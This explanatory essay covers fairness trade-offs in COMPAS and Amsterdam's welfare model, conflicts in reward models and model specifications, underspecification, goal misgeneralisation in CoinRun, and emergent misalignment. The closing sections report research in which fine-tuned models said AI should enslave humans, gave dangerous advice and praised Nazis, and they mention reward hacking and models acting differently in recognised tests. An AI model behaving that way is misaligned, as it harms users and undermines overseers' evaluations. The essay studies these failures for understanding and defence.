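COMPAS is a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It runs from 1 to 10, and its developer, Northpointe, labels scores of 5 to 7 medium risk and 8 to 10 high. In 2016, journalists at the non-profit newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, where officials used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how they matched the scores with two years of later arrests, treating any score above 4 as a flag. (An arrest is only a proxy for a crime, but the conflict described here would remain even with a perfect record of who did what.)

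| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

The journalists stressed the second and third rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been flagged. Among those who did reoffend, White defendants were more likely than Black defendants to have received a low score. Northpointe replied with the last row. Roughly six in ten flagged defendants of either race went on to reoffend, so a flag meant about the same thing for both groups.

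Both sides' numbers were correct. Both calculations use the same 805 people who were flagged but did not reoffend. ProPublica divided them by everyone who did not reoffend, while Northpointe's measure compares them with everyone who was flagged. A defendant who will not reoffend cares about the first figure, the false positive rate (FPR), because it is the chance of being flagged anyway. A judge looking at a high score cares about the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that turn out to be right. The third row is the false negative rate (FNR), the share of reoffenders that the score misses.

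### Why the error rates could not match

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides were asking for things that exclude each other. Her argument needs only counting. Take 1,000 defendants, of whom a share p will reoffend. The model misses a share FNR of the reoffenders, so it correctly flags 1,000 × p × (1 − FNR) people. Correct flags are a share PPV of all flags, so each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the 1,000 × (1 − p) people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

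FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the model has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 for each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The model flags 300 of them, and since they make up 60% of its flags, it also flags 200 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The model flags 180 of them and 120 of the other 700, a false positive rate of about 17%. At these reoffending rates, neither false positive rate can change unless the PPV or the FNR changes.

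The conflict disappears if the two groups reoffend at the same rate, or if no flag is ever wrong, because the PPV is then 1 and both false positive rates are zero. A model that never flags a reoffender also satisfies the formula, but it would be useless. Otherwise, adding parameters cannot remove the conflict, because the formula does not depend on how the model works. It applies to a two-variable regression, a trillion-parameter network or a judge's intuition.

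Better predictions make the conflict smaller. With a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, the two false positive rates fall to 10% and 4.3%, and the errors harm far fewer people. But the first group's rate is still 2.3 times the second's, as before, because when both groups have the same PPV and FNR, the ratio depends only on their values of p.

The Broward figures fit this. At those rates of reoffending, a score with equal PPVs and equal FNRs would have given Black defendants 1.6 times the false positive rate of White defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mostly because COMPAS also classified a larger share of Black reoffenders as high-risk. Chouldechova found that the imbalance persisted with a cut-off of 7, which is higher than the ProPublica cut-off that some critics thought was too low.

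A court could instead require equal error rates. If COMPAS's false positive and false negative rates in each group had matched its overall rates, 67% of flagged Black defendants would have reoffended, compared with 56% of flagged White defendants. A judge would then have to interpret the same score differently depending on race, or accept that it overstates the risk of White defendants relative to Black defendants.

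Which requirement deserves priority depends partly on what happens to people who are flagged. Chouldechova analyzed a simple policy that gives flagged defendants longer sentences. If a flag adds a year, Black defendants who would not have reoffended serve, on average, about 2.6 months more than White defendants who would not have reoffended. If a flag brings help, as with a federal score meant to guide support after conviction, a false positive may do the person little harm, and missing someone who needs help becomes the more serious error.

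*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports a mistake in the data's cut-off dates that inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affects the two sides' figures differently. Correcting it barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, but putting the lower reoffending rate into the formula reduces the PPV, the share of flags that were right, from 61% to about 52%.

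### Two variables instead of 137

COMPAS was also far more complex than its accuracy required. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, reported that a linear predictor with two features, the defendant's age and number of previous convictions, performed almost as well as COMPAS with its 137. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, the small model matched COMPAS in bias as well as accuracy, as expected from the formula.

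Dressel and Farid also found that people with little or no experience of criminal justice predicted as well as COMPAS. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, repeated the experiment with nearly the same result. When participants learned after each case whether they had been right, they reached 64% accuracy, compared with 65% for COMPAS and 68% for a logistic regression that Lin and colleagues fitted. Always predicting that a person would not reoffend would have been 55% accurate on ProPublica's data.

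The long questionnaire was not measurably more accurate than a formula that a court clerk could work out on paper. Extra complexity can still help with other tasks, such as recognising a photograph, which no two-variable formula can do. But the result suggests that those two variables already contain most of the information about reoffending in the available records, and that much of the rest depends on things that have not happened yet, such as whether the defendant finds a job. Where a small model is as accurate as a large one, it also lets defendants check their own scores. But a readable formula is subject to the same arithmetical limits as an unreadable one, and a Dutch city later found that readability guarantees little.

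### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications to investigate, a job that caseworkers did by hand. The city knew the risks from a national scandal over child-care benefits, in which the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The scandal brought down the Dutch government in 2021. Guo and Geiger (2025) reported on the project for *MIT Technology Review* in *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, with the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*.

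The model was an explainable boosting machine, which is related to boosted trees but lets people see how much each input contributes to the score. It used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The training labels recorded what investigators had concluded, and the city admitted that these labels were partly subjective.

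Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives error rates that show the same conflict as COMPAS. Among applicants with nothing to investigate, the first version flagged 44% of those without Dutch nationality and 26% of Dutch nationals, so by that measure it was unfair to non-Dutch applicants. It was unfair to Dutch nationals when measured by the share of flags that were wrong, which was 40% for them and 33% for non-Dutch applicants.

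The city had to pick one measure. To spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, it chose the share of everyone in a group who was wrongly flagged. It tested the model against this measure, corrected it, and ran it on live applications in the summer of 2023. The city also measured its caseworkers the same way, which few organisations do.

| Stage | Nationality: who was wrongly flagged more often | Sex: who was wrongly flagged more often |
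|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals | Women |
| First model | People without Dutch nationality, by 30%; non-Western nationals nearly twice as often as Western ones | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, in testing | Almost no difference | Men |
| Corrected model, in the live pilot | Dutch nationals | Women, by 22% |

The city corrected the model by changing how much each past case counted in the fitting. Among cases that investigators had found worth pursuing, it gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western ones. Among the rest, it did the opposite. This weighting makes the groups' rates of faulty applications look more alike, and the fairness conflict would disappear if those rates were the same. But it changes only the training data. If the recorded difference came from biased investigators, reducing it brings the model closer to the truth, but if the difference was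 real, future applicants will still differ.

Even in testing, the correction widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong, and it made matters worse for full-time parents, whom the model already flagged wrongly more often than other people. Lighthouse Reports writes that reducing one kind of bias will always increase another. That claim is stronger than the formula supports, since the formula only rules out equality on every measure at once. A poor model can sometimes improve on all of them by becoming more accurate.

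In the pilot, the corrected model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and its flags were no more likely to be right. Part of the reason is probably that the cut-off for a flag was too low, since more than half the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Nobody has explained why the bias reversed. Chance may have contributed, because the pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications, which is not many after splitting them by nationality or sex.

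Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. Amsterdam estimates that it spent about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for consultants. The city went back to its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told Guo and Geiger that he found this hard to accept, because going back was also a decision and the old process was biased too.

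A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had opposed Smart Check long before the pilot. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council did not want the city to score people at all, so no choice between error rates would have met its objection.

### Whether to predict at all

The council's view has an academic counterpart. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object to a specific kind of decision, in which an organisation uses machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then acts on the prediction. They distinguish this from software that applies rules people wrote and from models that copy past human judgments. For example, a college that admits applicants according to their predicted grades is doing it, but a college that trains a model to imitate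 its admissions officers is not. (Smart Check was closer to the second kind, since it learned from investigators' findings.)

Wang and her colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and examined eight closely, including COMPAS and the hospital score that predicted costs. They made seven objections and found at least partial evidence for every objection in every case. Several concern matters that people can sometimes repair, such as a poor target or training data from the wrong population. Three are harder to engineer away:

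- A good prediction doesn't say what to do. Setting a higher bail because a defendant looks risky can itself make reoffending more likely.
- Many social outcomes are hard to predict with any method. When outside researchers tested a widely sold warning system for sepsis, the chance that it ranked a patient with the condition above one without it was 63%, while its maker had claimed 76% to 83%.
- People need a way to contest a decision about them. Hearing their objections properly takes staff and time, which uses up much of the saving that made automation attractive.

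An invented example shows how these add up. A state lets teenagers drive if a model predicts that they will be safe, and it expects to license 10% more teenagers while having 15% fewer accidents among them. But the model favours rich neighbourhoods, families move house to improve a child's score, and teenagers who are turned down can't find out why. Wang and colleagues think most people would reject this scheme immediately, and that they accept similar ones in courts and hospitals mainly out of habit.

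Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems should count as illegitimate unless their developers can show how they avoid the seven flaws. This puts the burden of proof on developers but stops short of a ban. The abstract of the 2024 journal version is milder in tone, replacing the draft's phrase "presumptively illegitimate" with the claim that these systems fail on their own terms.

The obvious reply is that somebody will make the decision anyway, and human judges may do it worse. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues made this argument about bail decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Using records from New York City, they simulated releasing defendants in order of predicted risk. They concluded that this could reduce crime without jailing more people, or jail fewer people without increasing crime. The simulation had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if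 released, which nobody observed, so it is weaker evidence than a field trial would be.

The experiments on predicting reoffending give the reply some support. Although untrained people did as well as COMPAS on the Broward data, Lin and colleagues found that algorithms beat people on three other datasets. Human judgment also varies from one judge to the next, as Wang and colleagues accept.

The disagreement is largely about whether a prediction is enough to make a good decision. Kleinberg and other colleagues had argued elsewhere that many policy decisions resemble deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where a forecast is all you need because the umbrella has no effect on the rain. Wang and colleagues looked for real cases like this and say they found none. Bail isn't one, since someone who is jailed can lose their job or home, and jail can change what they do later. But jail has these effects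 even when a judge decides without a model, so this objection is a reason to get better evidence about them rather than return to intuition.

Accuracy also doesn't answer every objection. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025), one of Wang's co-authors, asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial gap. Detaining people for what they might do raises the same doubts either way. He treats measures such as false positive rates as warning signs that the wider system may have a problem, and thinks nobody should assume a system is fair because it meets them. Offering an appeal may not win people over either. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in AI decisions, which they still rejected.

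Wang and colleagues seem right about the burden of proof, even if one shares Kleinberg's optimism. Amsterdam in effect accepted that burden when it measured its caseworkers, published its criteria and ran a live trial. The trial showed within months that a promising model was no improvement. Without it, the city would have had only the model's good test results to go on.

### Raters who disagree

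Requirements for language models also conflict, but developers rarely write them down as numbers. Fitting a single reward model to ratings from people who disagree settles the disagreement, usually without anyone deciding how.

Suppose users ask a chatbot whether to leave a secure job, and 60% of raters prefer a frank recommendation while 40% prefer a balanced list of considerations. The reward model fits these ratings best by scoring the frank answer 0.41 points higher, because the logistic function turns a lead of 0.41 into a probability of 60%. The harder the developers then train the language model towards higher scores, the closer it comes to giving the frank answer every time and never giving the balanced list that 40% of raters prefer.

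The score doesn't show that the raters were split. A lead of 0.41 would also result if all the raters were nearly indifferent and each picked the frank answer six times out of ten, and then no one would lose much. The ratings also don't record how strongly people feel, so the 40% may have cared far more than the 60%. If the developers had recruited slightly different raters, of whom 45% preferred frankness, the trained model would have leaned the other way for everybody.

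Some disagreements can't be expressed as scores. Suppose three equally large groups of raters rank three answers. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of the raters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts that raters will split evenly on every pair, even though each pair has a two-thirds majority.

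As with COMPAS, a model with more parameters would not help, because the difficulty comes from giving each answer one score for everyone. If the raters differ only in taste, the developers can let users choose a frank or a balanced style, an option that courts do not have. This fails when people disagree about what the model should tell others, such as whether it should explain how a poison works to anyone who asks.

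### When written principles collide

Developers can make some of these choices openly by writing principles for the model in a document called a constitution or model specification. These principles guide the people or programs that grade answers during training. But the principles also conflict, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that whoever or whatever ranks the answers must then choose between them, which leaves a good deal of discretion to the raters and the training process.

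Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such conflicts on a large scale. They started from 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that bring the two values in a pair into conflict. In one request, a user about to address a board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Doing what the user asks conflicts with giving the company sound advice.

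The researchers put the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 6 according to how far it favoured each value. In a set of about 300,000 requests, more than 220,000 produced a marked disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced one among most of the models. Models from different companies tended to favour different values. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, for example, while OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency.

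Models from different companies might disagree only because the companies chose different principles. A better test is whether models trained on the same document disagree, so Zhang and colleagues checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification, the only detailed public one at the time. Three language models acted as judges. A majority of them found that all five models violated the specification in 0.7% of cases when the models gave similar answers, and in 9.7% when the answers differed most.

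The increase matters because varied answers ought to make it more likely that at least one is acceptable. If all five break the rules in different ways, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. Zhang and colleagues found cases like this when they read the requests. The specification required models to assume that users have good intentions and to avoid helping with harm. For some requests with both research uses and dangerous ones, refusing breached the first principle and answering breached the second.

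The figures don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, since the researchers designed the requests to cause trouble. Some of the failures may also be mistakes by the models, or by the judges, who agreed only 68% to 77% of the time. If one judge's objection is enough to fault an answer, the 9.7% rises to 49.4%. The majority verdict hid most of the judges' disagreement, much as a single reward score hides disagreement among raters.

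The judges often disagree about things that people would also disagree about. A parent asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 judged the answer acceptable because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged it inaccurate because it left out well-established theories. Zhang and colleagues suggest using such cases to find passages that need clearer definitions or more examples. OpenAI could add a sentence on whether an omission counts as an inaccuracy. The judges would then probably agree, but either the parent or the people who worry about the child's education would still be dissatisfied.

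## Finding out which rule the model has learned

Suppose the warehouse supervisor now records two numbers for every order: x1, how many items the customer ordered, and x2, how many items the packer scanned. Every item takes exactly one minute to pack. Nothing was out of stock while the supervisor timed orders, so x1 and x2 are equal throughout the data. The supervisor fits a formula that multiplies x1 by one weight and x2 by another, then adds the results.

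Any two weights that add up to 1 fit these orders perfectly. Then a customer orders a single item that is out of stock, so x1 is 1 and x2 is 0. There is nothing to pack, so the right answer is 0 minutes, but the formula predicts a time equal to the first weight.

| Weight on x1 | Weight on x2 | Prediction for 5 ordered, 5 scanned | Prediction for 1 ordered, 0 scanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
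| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 5.5 | −4.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| −99 | 100 | 5 | −99 |

The final weights depend on the starting weights. Because the two inputs are identical, gradient descent moves both weights by the same amount at every step, so the gap between them never changes. If both start at 0, they end at 0.5 each. If the first starts at 10 and the second at 0, they end at 5.5 and −4.5.

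The usual check is to hold back some of the data, fit the model on the rest and measure its error on the held-back part. Here every row of the table passes with zero error, because x1 and x2 are equal in the held-back orders too. A thousand more orders of the same kind would not distinguish between the rows, but a single out-of-stock order in the training data would determine both weights.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do about equally well on data held back from training. The supervisor can use a good test score to predict how the model will do on orders like the old ones, but not to find out which of the equally good rules it has learned. The difference between those rules starts to matter only when the orders change.

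### The asthma rule

Sometimes the data support only one rule, and that rule is dangerous. In the 1990s, an American project trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. The most accurate was a neural network, with an AUC (the chance of ranking a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived) of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for a logistic regression.

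One of the researchers had also used the same records to train a system that produced readable rules, and one of those rules was that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Using such a model to decide who could go home would have deprived them of that care. The researchers decided not to use the neural network, because it had presumably learned the same pattern and nobody could tell what else it had learned.

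Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, returned to the problem with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), using the records of about 14,000 patients. On these records, their readable model was at least as accurate as two unreadable ones. It reached an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and 0.849 for a set of boosted trees. A plain logistic regression reached 0.843.

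The readable model exposed the rule because it calculates a separate contribution for each input, plus a few for pairs of inputs, and adds them up. Anyone can plot each contribution on its own graph, and the graph for asthma shows it lowering the predicted risk. A random forest may use asthma at thousands of branches, each time in combination with other answers, so no single number represents its effect. A doctor can also easily remove the rule from the readable model by setting asthma's contribution to zero and leaving the rest alone. Amsterdam's explainable boosting machine belongs to the same family as the readable model.

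Removing the rule would probably make the model score slightly worse on the hospital's records, because asthmatic patients in those records did die less often. Someone who judged the two versions by test score alone would put the rule back.

D'Amour and colleagues don't count the pneumonia case as underspecification, because the asthma pattern improves predictions on the records and any accurate model will tend to learn it. In the packing example, by contrast, the data leave the choice of rule open. They mention a similar case to the pneumonia one, in which a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks reflect a doctor's opinion, so using them raises accuracy, but a patient no doctor has seen yet will have no marks.

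Interpreting readable coefficients also requires knowledge of the subject. A statistician without medical training might have accepted the asthma rule, and someone might conclude from the weight of −4.5 per scanned item in the packing formula that scanning saves time.

### Fitting the same model again

A reviewer can detect underspecification without reading the model. The reviewer fits it several times, changing only something that shouldn't matter, such as the random starting weights, and checks whether the fitted versions give the same results on unfamiliar cases.

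The smallest example in D'Amour and colleagues' paper is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the number of people an infected person infects per day at the start and the number of days they stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, case numbers grow at a rate equal to the first number minus the reciprocal of the second. The three invented epidemics below have the same early growth rate, so early case counts aren't enough to distinguish them. The last column follows from the model's equations, assuming almost everyone is susceptible at the start.

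| Infections per day | Days infectious | Early growth rate per day | Share of people infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.2 | 4.5% |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4% |

When the researchers fitted the model to the early part of a simulated epidemic, its forecast of the peak depended on the starting value they chose for the infectious period. Forecasts that fitted the early cases identically differed by orders of magnitude at the peak. Epidemiologists avoid this problem by using outside knowledge, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus. Those measurements would rule out the last row for most diseases.

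Real linear models have the same weakness. Genetic risk scores add up small contributions from many gene variants, and neighbouring variants are often near-duplicates, much like x1 and x2. The researchers built 1,000 scores for eye pressure, each using a different representative from every cluster of near-duplicates. All 1,000 performed about equally well on British people whose data had not been used to build them. On people in the same database whom the researchers classed as non-British, the scores' performance varied far more, and a score's rank in the first group barely predicted its rank in the second (correlation 0.135).

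They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with different random seeds. On ordinary photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times as much. This wider spread is the evidence of underspecification, because it means that the training data did not determine how the network handles pixelated photographs. The lower average shows only that they are harder to classify. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs also did not reliably predict how well it would do on pixelated ones.

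A bigger network with far more training data did better on every test but had the same problem. It got 86.2% of ordinary photographs right, and the standard deviation of its accuracy rose from 0.09 percentage points on those to 1.9 points on photographs with reduced contrast.

The researchers trained BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, from scratch five times. They then fine-tuned each copy 20 times, training it further to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 versions agreed well with human judgments. The researchers tested whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. They compared the answers with the share of women who work in each profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some versions relied on gender stereotypes far more than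 others with the same training and about the same test score. A company that had trained only one version would not have known from its test score how much it relied on them.

Refitting finds a rule only if the copies differ on it. Fifty random forests trained on the pneumonia records would probably all predict a lower risk for patients with asthma. D'Amour and colleagues describe their method as conservative because a few reruns cover only a small part of the range of models the procedure could have produced.

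### The agent that ran past the coin

Refitting would also have missed the failure that Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced on purpose in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "run to the right" would have earned the same reward.

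When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the monsters as well as before, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from a capability failure, in which a model stops behaving sensibly in unfamiliar surroundings. The result was the same across several random seeds, so retraining the agent would not have revealed the problem.

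Success rates can hide which rule a model has learned. *CoinRun* (2023) reports on a later rerun of the experiment, in which an agent trained on 100,000 ordinary levels got the moved coin 59% of the time. A baseline agent got it 55.5% of the time, since a character crossing a level often bumps into the coin by accident. The paper adds that the trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

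Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, as one out-of-stock order would have done for the packing formula. In an independent replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But someone has to suspect that the coin's position matters before they vary it. In a maze version, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. The training had not determined whether colour or shape counted, and for a more complicated task, probably no one could list all such ambiguities in advance.

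As in the packing failure, two rules agree on all the training data and the procedure happens to settle on the wrong one. The reward was correct, so the flaw was in the data, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define as part of the proxy. But while a formula with a bad weight gives a wrong number, an agent with the wrong aim keeps using its skills to pursue that aim, and can get further the more skilled it is.

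Langosco and colleagues can call this an "aim" without assuming that the agent wants anything. They ask whether its behaviour is more probable for something that maximises some reward than for an arbitrary fixed set of reactions. They calculated this exactly in a small grid world. A policy that reliably walked to where the target used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that got stuck when its starting point changed had a probability of 0.07. They accept that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments, so for a modern agent "it has the wrong goal" remains an interpretation of its behaviour.

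### Insecure code and talk of enslaving humans

Language models can learn a much broader rule from their training data than the developers intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security hole and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. When asked harmless questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it also sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice or praised Nazi ideology.

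The *Nature* version of *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time after fine-tuning and 0% before. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%. These rates come from eight questions that the researchers selected because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. The lower figure is a better guide to how often users would encounter the problem, though 6% is still a lot for a model that gave no such answers before.

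The controls are the most informative part of the study. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. In another control, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. Those models did not become broadly misaligned either. The effect appeared reliably in repeated training, with ten runs on insecure code and six for each control.

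Since the code in that last control was identical, insecure code alone can't be the cause. Betley and colleagues hypothesize that the apparent intention behind the answers matters. The original data fit a narrow rule, "put security holes in code", but they also fit a broad one, "be the sort of assistant that harms its users". When the user has asked for the holes, supplying them is helpful, so the broad rule no longer fits. Adding a reason to the request therefore separates the two rules, as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

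Other narrow data can have the same effect. Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers. Many of the numbers it produced had bad associations, such as 666. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the numbers without the instruction. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers, mostly when the question had the same format as the training examples. Wang, Tian and colleagues write in a 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that the effects of rewarding a model for exploiting loopholes can spread in a similar way.

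### How small a model can be affected

Edward Turner and colleagues reported the effect in models with about 0.5 billion parameters, the smallest in which anyone has reported it and only four times the size of the GPT-2 in Anand's spreadsheet. In their 2025 experiments, which Betley and colleagues summarise, Turner's team trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports instead of code. Models from various families, with up to 32 billion parameters, gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. In most families the rate rose with size.

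Schreiber and Goldstein's results seem to contradict this. They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of twelve open models fine-tuned on insecure code, Qwen3-235B (235 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion). Three others showed it with one random seed but not with a second.

The contradiction is probably smaller than it looks, because the two teams measured different things. Bad medical advice is openly harmful, so learning to give it is closer to learning to be harmful in general than learning to write subtle bugs is. Schreiber and Goldstein also set a stricter standard. Because any fine-tuning can weaken some good behaviour, they counted an effect only if the model trained on insecure code did significantly worse than one trained on secure code. Size does seem to matter, but nobody has found a size below which models are safe whatever data they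 are trained on.

The rates are also sensitive to experimental details. Most studies have another language model grade the answers, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which changing the judge or the pass mark substantially changed the measured rate for the same answers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. They reproduced the effect, and at first the model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and to resist becoming misaligned again. Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the risky advice could make the model misaligned again.

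### Why narrow training spreads

Betley and colleagues found that a base model, which has only learned to predict text, also became misaligned after training on insecure code. This ruled out the popular explanation that the effect is a by-product of the safety training that commercial models receive.

The leading explanation is that a language model already has something like a set of characters, because it learned to imitate many kinds of writer. On this view, training on insecure code strengthens a malicious character, which then appears in answers to other questions. A team at OpenAI found a feature in a model's internal activity that fits this description and called it a "toxic persona". Other studies found directions in this activity that researchers could add to make misaligned answers more common or subtract to make them less common.

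Several papers from 2026 look for the cause in the model before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity that each test question produced in the original model, and could predict from it how well aligned the answer would be after fine-tuning. They also varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. This makes the case look more like CoinRun, where every run learned the same wrong rule, than like the image classifiers, where the rule learned depended on chance. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) similarly suggests that the spread of misalignment, though surprising to people, may follow from which texts the original model already represents as similar. It also objects that the persona studies depend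 on subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internal activity.

Schreiber and Goldstein attributed the effect to overtraining. They saved copies of their models at intervals and found that, on average, a model had learned 93% of the coding task before any misalignment appeared. In five of the seven cases with misalignment, they could have stopped training before it appeared and kept at least 90% of the task performance. Betley and colleagues had concluded from experiments on a 32-billion-parameter model that early stopping would not be a simple fix, because the model was still getting better at the task when misalignment appeared.

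Both findings can be true, depending on how much task performance a developer will give up. But Schreiber and Goldstein called a copy safe if its misalignment was not statistically significant, and a small effect can easily fall short of significance. Their result also concerns when the misalignment appears and doesn't explain why the extra training produces malice instead of, say, worse grammar, so it is compatible with the persona account. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the question as open, which seems right because the studies used different models, data and training methods.

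### What each way of looking can establish

The methods in these studies don't work equally well at every size.

| Method | Regression | Image classifier or game agent | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the coefficients | Gives the complete rule | Shows millions of numbers without clear meanings | Shows billions of numbers without clear meanings |
| Refitting | Takes seconds and exposes weights the data leave open | Affordable, but misses errors that all copies share | Affordable for fine-tuning, rarely for the original training |
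| Testing on shifted data | A reviewer can work out the prediction for any case | Finds wrong rules if someone thinks of the right change | The same, with far more possible changes |
| Examining internal activity | Adds nothing to the coefficients | Gives clues that may not match the behaviour | Can find features that influence behaviour, but gives no complete rule |

With a regression, a reviewer should read the coefficients and then refit the model, because coefficients look exact even when the data barely constrain them. If the weights in the packing formula change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 5.5 and −4.5 when the refit starts from a different point, the reviewer knows not to trust either pair on an order where x1 and x2 differ. Even with both steps, catching the asthma rule would have required somebody who knew how hospitals treat asthma.

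For larger models, researchers rely mostly on tests with shifted data. One failure, such as an agent missing a coin that has been moved, is enough to prove that a model has learned the wrong rule, but passing can't prove that it has learned the right one. An agent that finds coins anywhere in a level may still fail if the coin changes colour, and a pass is even weaker evidence when a model behaves differently in tests it recognises. The tests also have to vary the right part of the input. Rao and colleagues tried a standard set of harmful requests on their spoiled model and saw no strong sign of misalignment, because the training had changed how it answered harmless questions.

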